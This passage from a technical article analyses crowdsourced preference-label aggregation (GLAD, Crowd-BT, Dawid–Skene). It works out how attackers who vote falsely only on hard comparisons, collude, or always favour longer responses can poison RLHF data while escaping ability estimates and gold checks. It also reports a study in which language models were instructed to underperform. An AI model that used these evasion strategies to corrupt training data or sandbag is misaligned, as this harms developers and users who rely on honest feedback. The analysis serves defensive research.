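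GLAD estimates each item's β freely, so four split votes can make an item look hard regardless of the votes on other items. The Bradley–Terry version restricts difficulty, because the gap between A and B must agree with every other comparison that involves either response. If raters strongly prefer A to C and C to B, then the gap between A and B is large, and a vote for B looks like the rater's error rather than a sign that the two are close. This constraint disappears if each response appears in a single comparison and has its own free score, since the gap can then take any value. A reward model restores some of the constraint because it computes scores from the text, so comparisons between similar responses have to share the same pattern.

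### The crowd version of Bradley–Terry

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, took a different route. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a quality η, the probability that the rater's vote agrees with the true preference. The true preference is itself uncertain and follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is better than B, then

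P(rater i prefers A to B) = η_i p + (1 − η_i)(1 − p).

With η = 1 this is the ordinary formula. With η = 0.5 the probability is always one half, so the rater's votes have no effect on the scores. With η = 0 the votes count in reverse, as negative ability does in GLAD. Chen and colleagues use this to argue against a rival method that models a rater's quality as noise variance. Variance can make a rater's votes less informative but can't reverse them, so that method treats someone who always lies much like someone who guesses.

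The next table gives the probability of a vote for the better response under both versions.

| Rater | Gap 0 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale γ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| Scale γ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Under Crowd-BT, a rater with η = 0.9 stays below 90% accuracy even on the clearest comparisons, which fits a rater who sometimes clicks without reading. In the version with scales, the probability of an error approaches zero as comparisons get clearer, so one mistake on a clear comparison by an otherwise excellent rater lowers the estimated scale a lot.

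Both versions treat near-equal pairs the same way. When two responses have equal scores, every rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one, whatever the rater's quality, so a vote changes the scores but gives no information about the rater. In Chen and colleagues' online version, which updates the estimates after each vote, a vote for A on such a pair raises A's score in proportion to η − 0.5. A rater with an estimated η of 0.9 therefore has 80% of a perfect rater's influence on comparisons where his votes can't reduce that estimate. Once other votes separate the scores, a vote against the higher-scoring response lowers his estimated quality, but only slightly while the gap is small.

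Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 100 simulated objects, with 400 pairs and ten votes on each pair. They scored each method by the share of object pairs it ordered correctly. When the raters' average quality was 0.67, Crowd-BT ordered 87% of the pairs correctly and plain Bradley–Terry 80%. At an average quality of 0.5, the figures were 85% and 54%. When most raters were bad, with an average of 0.33, Crowd-BT ordered only 11% correctly if it started by assuming that every rater was perfect, but 90% if it started from each rater's accuracy on five gold pairs.

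The simulated raters made errors at the same rate on close pairs and clear ones, so the test doesn't show how Crowd-BT handles raters who err only on close pairs. When no expert is available to supply gold pairs, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. That rule leaves out the ambiguous pairs that a selective attacker would target.

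The gains were smaller with real raters. The researchers asked 624 people which of two documents was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly in its best setting, the variance method 68.6%, and plain Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley–Terry gave 67.0%. Most of these raters were good, and about half had an estimated quality close to 1, so a model of rater quality had little to correct.

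Recent work extends the approach to data for language models and makes it easier to fit. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds an explicit quality for each rater to Bradley–Terry and updates its estimates with exact formulas, whereas Crowd-BT needs numerical optimisation. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses iterative maximum likelihood to estimate rater reliability and the latent preference together from conflicting votes, then gives more weight in training to comparisons with more consistent support. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applies a Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each annotator to clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare questions, some deliberately ambiguous. It pools each clinician's votes across questions to smooth each question's labels, while preserving differences such as who breaks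 a tie.

These methods focus on differences between raters. Where they use a Bradley–Terry formula, difficulty enters through the gap between the scores, so a split vote implies that the two responses are about equally good. That is wrong for the many comparisons on which raters hold strong but opposite views. If half the raters love a response for its length and the other half dislike it for the same reason, it gets the same score as a response that nobody feels strongly about.

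### When difficulty parameters help

Paun and colleagues compared six models on four sets of labelled text. Their results for 800 sentence pairs, with ten labels each, show the separate contributions of ability and difficulty.

| Method | Correct labels | Correlation of estimated with true rater accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 0.78 |
| Difficulty only | 89% | 0.84 |
| Ability only (Dawid–Skene) | 92% | 0.89 |
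| Ability only, with raters' abilities drawn from a common population | 93% | 0.90 |
| Ability minus difficulty | 93% | 0.89 |

Modelling difficulty without ability did slightly worse than majority vote. Modelling both gave no more correct labels than the best model with ability alone, and no better estimates of the raters. On a small dataset of word meanings, the additive model's estimates of rater accuracy correlated less well with the truth than Dawid–Skene's did (0.80 against 0.90). Almost all the raters there were over 95% accurate, so there was little difficulty to model. On a third dataset, about the order of events, every method got 94% of labels right.

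The fourth dataset came from an online game in which players marked what words in a text refer to. Paun and colleagues could not fit either model with difficulty parameters to it because the data were too sparse. The median item had seven labels, more than the comparisons in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 receive, but half of the players had labelled 13 items or fewer. A developer could still fit such a model by using stronger priors, but with four votes on a comparison, much of the estimated difficulty would come from the prior.

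Having many votes per item doesn't guarantee that a difficulty parameter helps either. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), collected 40 labels for each of 240 photographs, asking whether each contained a duck. Ducks appeared in 100 photographs, Canada geese in 50, red-necked grebes in 50, and no visible bird in 40. Majority vote was right on 68.3% of them, GLAD on 60.4%, and Welinder and colleagues' own model on 75.4%. Answering "no duck" every time would have been right on 58.3%. Whitehill and colleagues had reported that GLAD outperforms majority vote on real data. Although Welinder and colleagues were testing a rival to GLAD, they tried several settings of GLAD's prior on ability and say they aimed for the best performance.

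The raters in this test used different definitions of a duck: one group accepted only ducks, another also accepted grebes, and a third accepted ducks, grebes and geese. GLAD can't represent raters who are consistently right on ducks and consistently wrong on grebes, just as it can't represent a selective attacker. Raters who share a mistaken criterion agree with one another, which can raise GLAD's estimates of their skill. Welinder and colleagues also simulated raters with different thresholds for giving a positive answer, and GLAD did worse than majority vote once the thresholds varied widely. Their model can separate the groups because it gives each rater a threshold and a set of weights on several hidden features of the image.

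Preference data resemble the duck photographs more than the X-rays in this respect. Some raters favour long answers and others favour short ones, and each group applies its own criterion consistently. A model with one ability per rater and one difficulty per comparison can account for their disagreements only by rating one group as less able or the comparisons as hard. Such a model would treat a group of accomplices who agree to favour one kind of response like any other group with a consistent taste.

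## One attacker who votes falsely only on hard items

Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, distinguish a "simple" adversary, who answers wrongly on every task he could solve, from a "crafty" one, who answers easy tasks correctly and lies only on the harder tasks he could solve. They wrote out the crafty adversary's answer probabilities but tested only simple adversaries in their experiments. A worked example for GLAD shows how much a crafty rater's score would drop.

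### A 200-item example

Suppose a rater of ability 2 labels 150 clear items with β = 2 and 50 hard items with β = 0.1. Under GLAD's formula, he has a 98.2% chance of being right on each clear item and 55.0% on each hard one. On average he gets 147.3 clear items and 27.5 hard ones right. Assume also that the developer knows every correct answer and every β. This is the best case for detection, because an attacker's votes can't shift the answers the developer scores him against.

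With the answers fixed, the maximum-likelihood ability is the value of α at which the M-step slope is zero:

2 × (clear items right − 150 / (1 + exp(−2α))) + 0.1 × (hard items right − 50 / (1 + exp(−0.1α))) = 0.

The table gives the solution for an honest rater, an attacker who votes falsely on all 50 hard items, and an attacker who votes falsely on 50 clear items. Both attackers vote like the honest rater on everything else.

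| Rater | Clear items right, of 150 | Hard items right, of 50 | Single accuracy | GLAD ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 147.3 | 27.5 | 87.4% | 2.00 |
| Wrong on all 50 hard items | 147.3 | 0 | 73.7% | 1.79 |
| Wrong on 50 clear items | 98.2 | 27.5 | 62.8% | 0.32 |

Lying on the hard items lowers the attacker's estimated GLAD ability by a tenth. The standard error of an estimate from these 200 votes is about 0.31, so an honest rater could easily score 1.79 by bad luck. GLAD weights votes by ability, so the attacker keeps about 90% of an honest rater's influence on any item. The calculation leaves out GLAD's priors, which would pull all three estimates slightly towards 1.

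The one-coin Dawid–Skene model, which gives each rater a single accuracy, penalises the attacker much more. An honest rater's vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 6.9, and the attacker's by only 2.8. But the model would penalise an honest rater who received more hard items just as much. GLAD's adjustment for difficulty protects both that rater and the attacker.

### Why false votes on hard items cost so little

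Under GLAD, the log-odds of a correct vote are αβ, so changing a vote from right to wrong lowers the record's log-probability by αβ. For a rater of ability 2, this penalty is 4 on a clear item and 0.2 on a hard one. The attacker changes an average of 27.5 hard votes from right to wrong, for a total penalty of 5.5. The rater who lies on 50 clear items changes an average of 49.1, for a total of 196.

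In the slope equation, each hard item has weight 0.1 and each clear item has weight 2, so the 27.5 lost hard votes lower the ability estimate as much as 1.4 extra errors on clear items would. The attacker's estimate stays between 1.79 and 2.27 however he votes on the hard items, and it would be 2.27 if he got all 50 right.

Fisher information measures how much an item reveals about a rater's ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an additive model with discrimination a as a² P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. GLAD's version replaces a with β. In the example, a clear item carries 0.071 units of information and a hard one 0.0025. The hard items receive a quarter of the votes but supply about 1% of the information. For a rater of ability 2, the most informative item has a β of about 1.2, and he answers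 it correctly 92% of the time.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that in their model an item is most informative near its difficulty, where success and failure are about equally likely. In GLAD, an item on which able raters have even odds must have a β near zero, so it reveals little about a rater's ability. The Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination, so it would treat the attacker very differently. Difficulties of −2 for the clear items and 1.8 for the hard ones reproduce the honest rater's accuracies of 98.2% and 55.0%. Each hard item then carries 14 times as much information as a clear one, and missing all 50 lowers the attacker's estimated ability from 2 to about 0.4.

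GLAD's assumption that hard items reveal little about skill protects the attacker. The Rasch model adjusts for difficulty without this assumption, but its ability estimates depend mostly on luck if everyone is close to guessing on the hard items.

GLAD protects the attacker only if it has estimated a low β for the hard items. With four votes on a comparison and the published priors, an even split gives a β of about 1. The next table shows the abilities recalculated with a higher β for the 50 hard items, with the honest rater still right on 55% of them.

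| β assigned to the hard items | Honest rater's ability | Ability if wrong on all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

When β is too high, GLAD overestimates how often raters should be right on the hard items, so it lowers its ability estimates for both the honest rater and the attacker when they get those items wrong. The gap between the two estimates grows from 0.2 to almost 0.5. Extra honest votes per comparison would let GLAD estimate a lower β, which would reduce the penalty for this attacker's false votes.

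### The evidence that the ability estimate leaves out

An honest rater of ability 2 misses each hard item with probability 0.45, so the probability that he misses all 50 is 0.45^50, or about 5 in 10^18. Even ten misses in a row would happen only about once in 3,000 tries. Anyone who knows the correct answers can therefore detect the attacker by counting his errors on the hard items alone.

Forensic psychiatrists use the same reasoning. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. Someone who was guessing would get ten in a row wrong about 0.1% of the time, so the suspect must have known the right answers.

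GLAD's likelihood gives this evidence little weight. It is the probability of the exact sequence of votes, and any sequence of 50 near-guesses is extremely improbable, including an honest one. The all-wrong sequence is only about 240 times less probable than a typical honest sequence. The attacker's record is suspicious because only one sequence has no right answers, while an enormous number have between 20 and 35. An ability estimate doesn't take this difference in the number of sequences into account.

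Checking how well the whole record fits the model doesn't help either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend person-fit statistics, which compare a test-taker's answers with those expected at the estimated ability, for catching selective underperformance. The standard statistic uses the difference between the log-probability of the record and its expected value. In GLAD, that difference is

α × (sum over the rater's items of β_j × (1 if the vote was right, 0 if wrong, minus the predicted chance)).

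The sum is the M-step slope, which is zero at the maximum-likelihood ability, so without priors the statistic is zero for every rater, whatever the votes. The attacker does better on clear items than expected for a rater of ability 1.79, and this exactly cancels his very poor record on hard ones. In the additive model, the difficulties stop the two from cancelling, so the statistic can detect him.

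The problem is that GLAD gives each rater a single ability for both clear and hard items. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) describes GLAD as roughly the one-dimensional case of Welinder and colleagues' model, which gives each rater several weights. A two-dimensional model could give the attacker a high ability on clear items and a strongly negative one on hard items, and would then reverse his votes on the hard items.

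However, counting errors on hard items requires the correct answers, and developers rarely have them, especially for comparisons that depend on taste.

### What a lone attacker has to know

Getting all 50 hard items wrong takes more skill than the example gives the attacker. A rater of ability 2 is right on 55% of the hard items when he tries. If he reports the opposite of his honest answers, he is right on 45%, or 22.5 of the 50 on average. An honest rater of the same ability gets 22 or fewer right about 8% of the time, so the count is weak evidence against the attacker. The attacker's single accuracy falls to 84.9% and his GLAD ability only to 1.96.

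Kurve and colleagues built this limit into their crafty adversary, who answers at random when a task exceeds his skill. To be wrong on every hard item, an attacker must judge those items far better than an honest rater with the same record on clear ones. He could do this if, for instance, he were an expert in a subject where most raters miss the mistakes. This attacker therefore needs the most skill, and he is also the easiest to detect by counting errors.

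*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same point about tests with two options per question. A score well below chance is nearly certain evidence that someone is deliberately inverting the answers, but many cheats never produce one. Cacioli told three small language models to underperform on questions with ten options. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing. One model, Llama-3-8B, shifted its answers towards the fifth and sixth options, wherever the correct answer was, and its lowest accuracy was 15.6%. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer, two of them fell well below chance, to as low as 2.4%. These two models knew enough to avoid correct answers, but the general instruction to do badly didn't make them do so.

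### An attacker who votes in one direction

An attacker who targets a reward model wants it to learn a particular preference, so he has little reason to vote falsely as often as possible. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), for example, studied attacks meant to make a language model write longer answers, which cost users more because providers commonly charge by length.

Suppose a rater votes honestly on the 150 clear items but always chooses the longer response on the 50 hard ones. If length is unrelated to which response is better, he gets about 25 of the hard items right, against 27.5 for an honest rater. The honest rater's count has a standard deviation of about 3.5 and is 25 or lower 28% of the time. The attacker's single accuracy is 86.2% and his GLAD ability is 1.98. It would take about 400 hard items for the expected gap between him and an honest rater to reach two standard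 deviations. Unlike the all-wrong attacker, he needs no special knowledge beyond recognising a hard comparison and seeing which response is longer.

Research on feigned impairment suggests that counting errors would miss this attacker. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 40% of people who feign an impairment on two-option tests deliberately choose wrong answers, while 45–50% mix right and wrong ones to look like guessers. The study asked students to feign red-green colour blindness over 100 trials and analysed those who said they had mixed their answers. On the standard version of the test, the number of right answers was no better than chance at separating these students from simulated guessers (area under the ROC curve 0.53). A rater who always chooses the longer response also scores like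 a guesser, without having to imitate randomness.

How often the longer response is the better one depends on the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that single features such as length had only weak effects in Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset, which suggests that an attacker who always chose the longer response would be right close to half the time. In the comparisons used for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was better in 99.3% of cases, while human judges chose the better one in only 66.9%, so the same attacker would look like the best rater. If shorter responses were usually better on the hard comparisons, the attacker would be wrong on most of them, and counting those errors could expose the attack.

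The attacker's bias towards longer responses is easier to detect than his errors. GLAD can't represent this bias. As *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains, GLAD models only the chance of a correct response, while the full Dawid–Skene model also captures a worker's bias towards particular answers. Whether Dawid–Skene captures this attacker's bias depends on how the developer codes the answers. If A and B are the left and right responses in random order, the attacker's accuracy is about 86% whichever is correct. If the developer codes each answer as "longer" or "shorter", and each is correct on half of the clear and half of the hard items, the attacker is right 98.7% of the time when the longer response is better and 73.7% when the shorter one is. The honest rater is right 87.4% of the time in both cases.

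The developer has to guess which feature the attacker favours, and honest raters may lean the same way. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), for example, found that winning responses in comparisons of clinical answers were systematically longer than losing ones. So a gap between a rater's two accuracies is suspicious only if it is much larger than other raters' gaps.

The table compares the three lone attackers in this setting, where the developer knows the correct answers and the longer response is better half the time.

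| Check | Wrong on all hard items | Reverses his own judgement on hard items | Always picks the longer response on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions, all of them clear | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Single accuracy, if all raters get the same mix of items | Caught | Usually escapes | Escapes |
| GLAD ability | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Number right on the hard items | Caught | Usually escapes | Escapes |
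| Accuracy when the longer response is right, against accuracy when the shorter one is | No gap | No gap | Caught |

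## Several attackers voting together on hard items

The calculations for a lone attacker assumed that the developer knows the correct answers. In practice the developer infers them from everyone's votes, so attackers who vote together can change the answers used to score them. Suppose that seven raters label all 200 items from the earlier example, 150 clear ones with β = 2 and 50 hard ones with β = 0.1. Five are honest and have ability 2, so each is right 98.2% of the time on a clear item and 55% on a hard one. The other two are attackers who vote honestly on the clear items and always vote for the wrong answer on the hard ones.

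### How two votes change the answer

Without attackers, the majority of the five honest raters is wrong when at least three of them err, which happens on 41% of hard items. When attackers add two false votes, only two honest raters need to err, and the majority is wrong 74% of the time. The table gives the chance of a wrong majority for different numbers of attackers, with ties broken by a coin toss.

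| Attackers voting against the truth | Hard item | Clear item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 58% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 85% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 8.7% |

Five honest raters almost never make two errors on a clear item, so two attackers who both vote for the wrong answer would nearly always be outvoted and lower their own scores.

This pair has to know the right answer to every hard item, which is a strong assumption. A pair without that knowledge can instead agree on a direction, such as always choosing the longer response. If the longer response is better half the time, it wins the vote on 87% of the hard items where it is better and on 74% of those where it is worse. Overall, the longer response wins 81% of hard items, compared with 50% without the attackers. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates colluding workers of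 this kind by drawing a random label for each task and having all the colluders give that label.

Accomplices also have to receive the same comparisons. If 10% of raters are attackers and the platform assigns work at random, only 15% of items with seven votes will have two or more attackers. An attacker can raise that share by opening many accounts (a Sybil attack). Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe this as a way to get enough false votes on chosen tasks.

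### Attackers score above honest raters

A method that has no known answers to check against scores raters by how often they agree with the answer it infers. Kurve and colleagues say their weighted voting method finds the skilled and honest workers essentially by their tendency to agree with each other. On the hard items, the majority is wrong 74% of the time, so the two attackers agree with it 74% of the time, while an honest rater agrees with it 62% of the time.

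The next table compares scores from known answers with scores from majority answers. The GLAD abilities are calculated assuming the model has the correct β for every item.

| | Attacker | Honest rater |
|---|---|---|
| Right on hard items | 0% | 55% |
| Agrees with the majority on hard items | 74% | 62% |
| Single accuracy on all 200 items, known answers | 73.7% | 87.4% |
| Single accuracy on all 200 items, majority answers | 92.2% | 89.2% |
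| GLAD ability, known answers | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| GLAD ability, majority answers | 2.10 | 2.04 |

Both methods now rank the attackers first. GLAD's gap of 0.06 is much smaller than the standard error of about 0.31 for an ability estimated from 200 votes, so GLAD can hardly tell attackers from honest raters. The attackers don't need a higher score than the honest raters, because an equal score already gives their votes full weight.

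The next round of estimation depends on which items the developer includes. If the developer fits the one-coin Dawid–Skene model to the hard items alone, perhaps to measure skill on contested comparisons, an attacker's vote now multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 0.744/0.256, or 2.9, and an honest vote multiplies them by 1.66. The two attackers together multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 8.4. When four honest raters are right and one is wrong, their votes multiply the odds of the right answer by only 1.66^3, or 4.6, so the attackers now win that item too. They lose only when all five honest raters are right, and the share of wrong answers rises from 74% to 95%.

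The attackers have an accuracy of 95% against these new answers, and the honest raters have 50%. In the next round, the honest votes have almost no weight and the attackers decide every hard item.

The clear items prevent this spiral. With all 200 items in the fit, an attacker's vote multiplies the odds by 11.9 and an honest rater's vote by 8.3. The two attackers together contribute a factor of about 140, but a four-to-one majority among the honest raters contributes about 570, so its answer stands. No inferred answer changes. If EM continues with probabilities instead of single answers, the estimated accuracies settle near 94% for the attackers and 88% for the honest raters, and the attackers' answer still leads on the same 74% of hard items.

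*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) writes out both EM steps with malicious workers included. With the honest votes fixed, the inferred answers and the estimated reliability of every worker, honest or malicious, depend only on what the malicious workers submit. In experiments, the attackers, who could see all the honest votes, received high reliability scores. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) reports a similar disguise in two models for numerical answers.

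### The item takes the blame

So far β has stayed fixed. GLAD also estimates it, from the same seven votes. To isolate this step, hold every ability at 2 and leave out the priors. If s = 1/(1 + exp(−2β)) is the chance that any one vote is right, the probability of a split of a votes to b is

½ × [s^a (1 − s)^b + s^b (1 − s)^a].

The two terms cover the two possible answers. For a 5–0 vote, the expression keeps growing as β grows, so the best-fitting β is unbounded and the item looks trivially easy. If two dissenting votes are added, making it 5–2, the bracket becomes u²(1 − 3u), where u = s(1 − s). This is largest at u = 2/9, which gives s = 2/3 and β = ln(2)/2, or about 0.35. The majority leads by three votes, and each doubles the odds of its answer, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 0.89.

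For a 4–3 or 3–2 vote, the expression is largest at β = 0, where every vote is a coin toss and the answer has a probability of 0.5. When all abilities are equal, the best-fitting β is above zero only if the square of the winning margin exceeds the number of votes. A 5–2 vote meets this condition because 3² = 9 is more than 7, but a 3–1 vote does not because 2² = 4 only equals the number of votes. With four votes per comparison, as in MultiPref, a single false vote can therefore make an otherwise unanimous item look like pure guesswork.

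The table follows the 50 hard items through this calculation. Votes for the truth come first in each pair.

| Honest votes | Share of hard items | Probability of the truth from honest votes | Votes with two attackers | Best-fitting β | Probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5% | 1.00 | 5–2 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 4–1 | 21% | 0.98 | 4–3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 34% | 0.50 | 3–4 | 0 | 0.50 |
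| 2–3 | 28% | 0.50 | 2–5 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 1–4 | 11% | 0.02 | 1–6 | 0.90 | under 0.01 |
| 0–5 | 2% | 0.00 | 0–7 | unbounded | 0.00 |

With honest votes alone, the model gives the true answer a probability of at least 0.98 on 26% of the hard items and at most 0.02 on 13%. When the attackers also vote, it favours the true answer on only 5% of the hard items and gives the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.89 on 41%. The remaining 54% are undecided.

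An error also lowers the M-step slope for a rater's ability less when β is small. If β stayed at 2 on the 5–2 item, each attacker's slope would be −1.96. At the new β of 0.35 it is −0.19, about a tenth as much, because the model now predicts that a third of all votes will be wrong. On a 4–3 item β is zero, so the votes don't change any rater's estimated ability. The attackers' slopes are slightly positive on the 2–5 and 1–6 items, where they are in the majority. Averaged over all the hard items, the slope is +0.026 per item for an attacker and −0.010 for an honest rater.

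### Why the votes cannot settle the question

A 5–2 vote could mean that the item is clear (β = 2) and two honest raters slipped, that the item is hard, or that the item is clear and two raters lied. If every ability is 2 and a liar inverts his answer, the votes have a probability of about 0.00015 in the first case, 0.008 in the second and 0.44 in the third, so lying explains them best by far. GLAD cannot represent this kind of selective lying because it gives each rater a single ability, and the attackers' honest votes on 150 clear items have already made theirs positive. Letting every rater switch between honesty and lying from item to item would not help, because the model would then have an unknown for every vote and could fit any votes perfectly.

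Giving raters a separate ability for hard items can also make it impossible to tell the honest raters from the attackers. A rater's reliability is θ = 2p − 1, where p is the accuracy, so a guesser has 0 and a perfect liar −1. On the hard items the honest raters have θ = 0.1 and the attackers −1. Suppose instead that the attackers have 1, the honest raters have −0.1, and the correct answer to every hard item is reversed. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, both versions give every possible pattern of votes the same probability, so no amount of data from these seven raters can separate them.

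*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes this symmetry and removes it by requiring at least three informative workers and a positive sum of reliabilities. On the hard items, the true sum is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the sign-reversed sum is +1.5, so requiring a positive sum selects the attackers' version.

*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions for this purpose: every worker is right at least half the time, the average worker is, or one particular worker is. The first leads to the wrong answers because the best fit under it treats the attackers as always right and the honest raters as guessing. The second also leads to the wrong answers, because average accuracy on the hard items is 39%, but appears to be 61% if the answers are reversed. The third works if the developer can name one rater who is better than chance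 on hard comparisons.

Han and colleagues write that the adversarial solution arises when most raters are worse than chance. Here two attackers among seven raters are enough to produce it, because the other five raters are barely better than chance. The two-dimensional model could identify a lone attacker when the answers are known, but it would therefore tend to rate a pair of attackers as reliable when the answers are unknown.

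GLAD also treats the votes on an item as independent given the true label and the model's parameters, so two votes that attackers coordinated beforehand count as two separate pieces of evidence. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes independence only for honest annotators, who must also be better than random, and lets adversaries violate it in any way. Agreement between attackers can then help detect them.

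More data of the same kind doesn't improve the difficulty estimates. In educational testing, a joint fit estimates a parameter for every pupil and every question at once. *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that when the number of questions is fixed, such a fit gets the question parameters wrong however many pupils take the test, because each new pupil adds another unknown. In GLAD, comparisons correspond to pupils, since each new one adds its own β, and raters correspond to questions.

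*Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) explains the intuition by counting parameters and answers. A test with N pupils and J questions has roughly N + J parameters and N × J answers, so the number of parameters per answer is about 1/J + 1/N. With four questions, this ratio never falls below one quarter, however many pupils take the test. Similarly, ten thousand comparisons with four votes each supply 40,000 votes to estimate 10,000 values of β and 10,000 unknown answers, and adding another ten thousand such comparisons doesn't change the ratio. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017) show in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* that a constrained joint fit can recover the parameters if the numbers of pupils and questions both grow, even when many answers are missing. For preference data, this is a reason to collect more votes on each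 comparison.

### What a prior on β changes

A prior keeps β from growing to infinity or shrinking to zero. The table compares the fit without a prior to the fit with GLAD's published prior. All abilities are still 2.

| Vote | β without a prior | Probability of the leading answer | β with the published prior | Probability of the leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | unbounded | 1.00 | 2.95 | over 0.99 |
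| 4–1 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.05 | over 0.99 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 5–2 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 4–3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The prior penalizes dissent more heavily, because errors count for more when β is higher. On a 5–2 item, each dissenter's slope is now −0.63 instead of −0.19. But on 74% of the hard items, the attackers are the majority and the dissenters are honest raters. Averaged over all the hard items, the slope is −0.04 for an attacker and −0.12 for an honest rater, so the prior penalizes honest raters three times as much. With the prior, the wrong answer also gets a probability of at least 0.75 on every hard item where attackers are the majority. These include the 34% with a 3–4 vote, which were undecided in the fit without a prior.

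If GLAD knew the true β of 0.1, a 4–3 vote would give the leading answer a probability of only 0.55, and a 5–2 vote 0.65. A developer who expects many ambiguous comparisons could get closer to these probabilities with a prior centred on a lower β. The attackers would then shift the soft labels less, but their estimated ability would also barely fall when they voted for the losing answer. Whitehill and colleagues suggest a prior that makes negative ability unlikely for mostly honest crowds, but it does not help against selective attackers, because the single ability GLAD assigns to each of them is positive anyway.

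Han and colleagues mention that the model could also predict an item's difficulty from its features, though they didn't test this. In preference data, a comparison between two nearly identical responses could then have a low β before anyone votes, so two false votes would have less influence on the estimate.

### When more votes help

Adding honest raters dilutes the votes of a fixed number of attackers. With two attackers, the majority is wrong on 74% of the hard items when there are five honest raters, 49% when there are 21, and 33% when there are 51. Five honest raters with no attackers are wrong on 41%, and it takes about 33 honest raters to get back to that rate with two attackers. Public preference datasets have three to five votes per comparison.

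Redundancy works much better on items that honest raters find clear. If 20 honest raters agree and two attackers dissent, the best-fitting β is 1.15 and the answer is safe. Each dissenter's slope is −1.05, more than five times as steep as with five honest raters. Redundancy also makes it harder to mistake a hard item for a clear one. Five honest raters all agree on 7% of the hard items, while ten all agree on only 0.3%.

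All this assumes that each item still has two attackers when votes are added. If attackers make up a fixed share of the pool, extra votes bring extra attackers. Doubling the raters on each hard item, from five honest raters and two attackers to ten and four, raises the chance of a wrong majority from 74% to 82%. If honest raters have accuracy p and attackers always vote against the truth, more votes improve the majority only when the attackers' share of the pool is below (2p − 1)/(2p). That limit is 49% on the clear items and 9% on the hard ones. With 10% attackers in the pool, the majority of seven votes is wrong on 51% of the hard items, compared with 39% when there are no attackers, and adding more votes cannot bring the error rate below 50%.

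This limit helps explain why redundancy has worked so well in experiments. In Tahmasebian and colleagues' tests, a dataset with three answers per task was easier to corrupt than one with 20. On synthetic data with 20% attackers, the inferred answers became more accurate as they added answers per task, but the number of tasks per worker made no significant difference. They assumed all tasks were equally hard, and their synthetic honest workers had an average reliability of 0.85, for which the limit is 41%. Kurve and colleagues simulated 100 workers of very uneven skill, 10% of them adversaries who lied on every task they could solve. When they raised the number of workers per task from 20 to 80, their model, run without known answers, gave an average of 13.4 wrong answers instead of 28.

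A developer could collect extra votes only on doubtful items, and Whitehill and colleagues propose choosing the next item to relabel to make the inferred labels more certain. Under the published prior, the doubtful items would be those with 4–3 or 3–4 votes, about 54% of the hard items in the example. For another 41%, the model assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.99 or more, so these items would be the last to get another vote.

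## Experiments on attackers who choose which items to corrupt

The worked examples show how selective attackers should fare if GLAD's assumptions hold. Only a few experiments have checked anything similar on real votes. Miao and colleagues attacked the full Dawid–Skene model. Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight ways of combining votes, but left out GLAD. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, let the attackers choose which items to label as well as how to label them, and GLAD was among their targets. (This is a different group from the designers of Crowd-BT.)

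| Study | What the attackers know | Who picks their items | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
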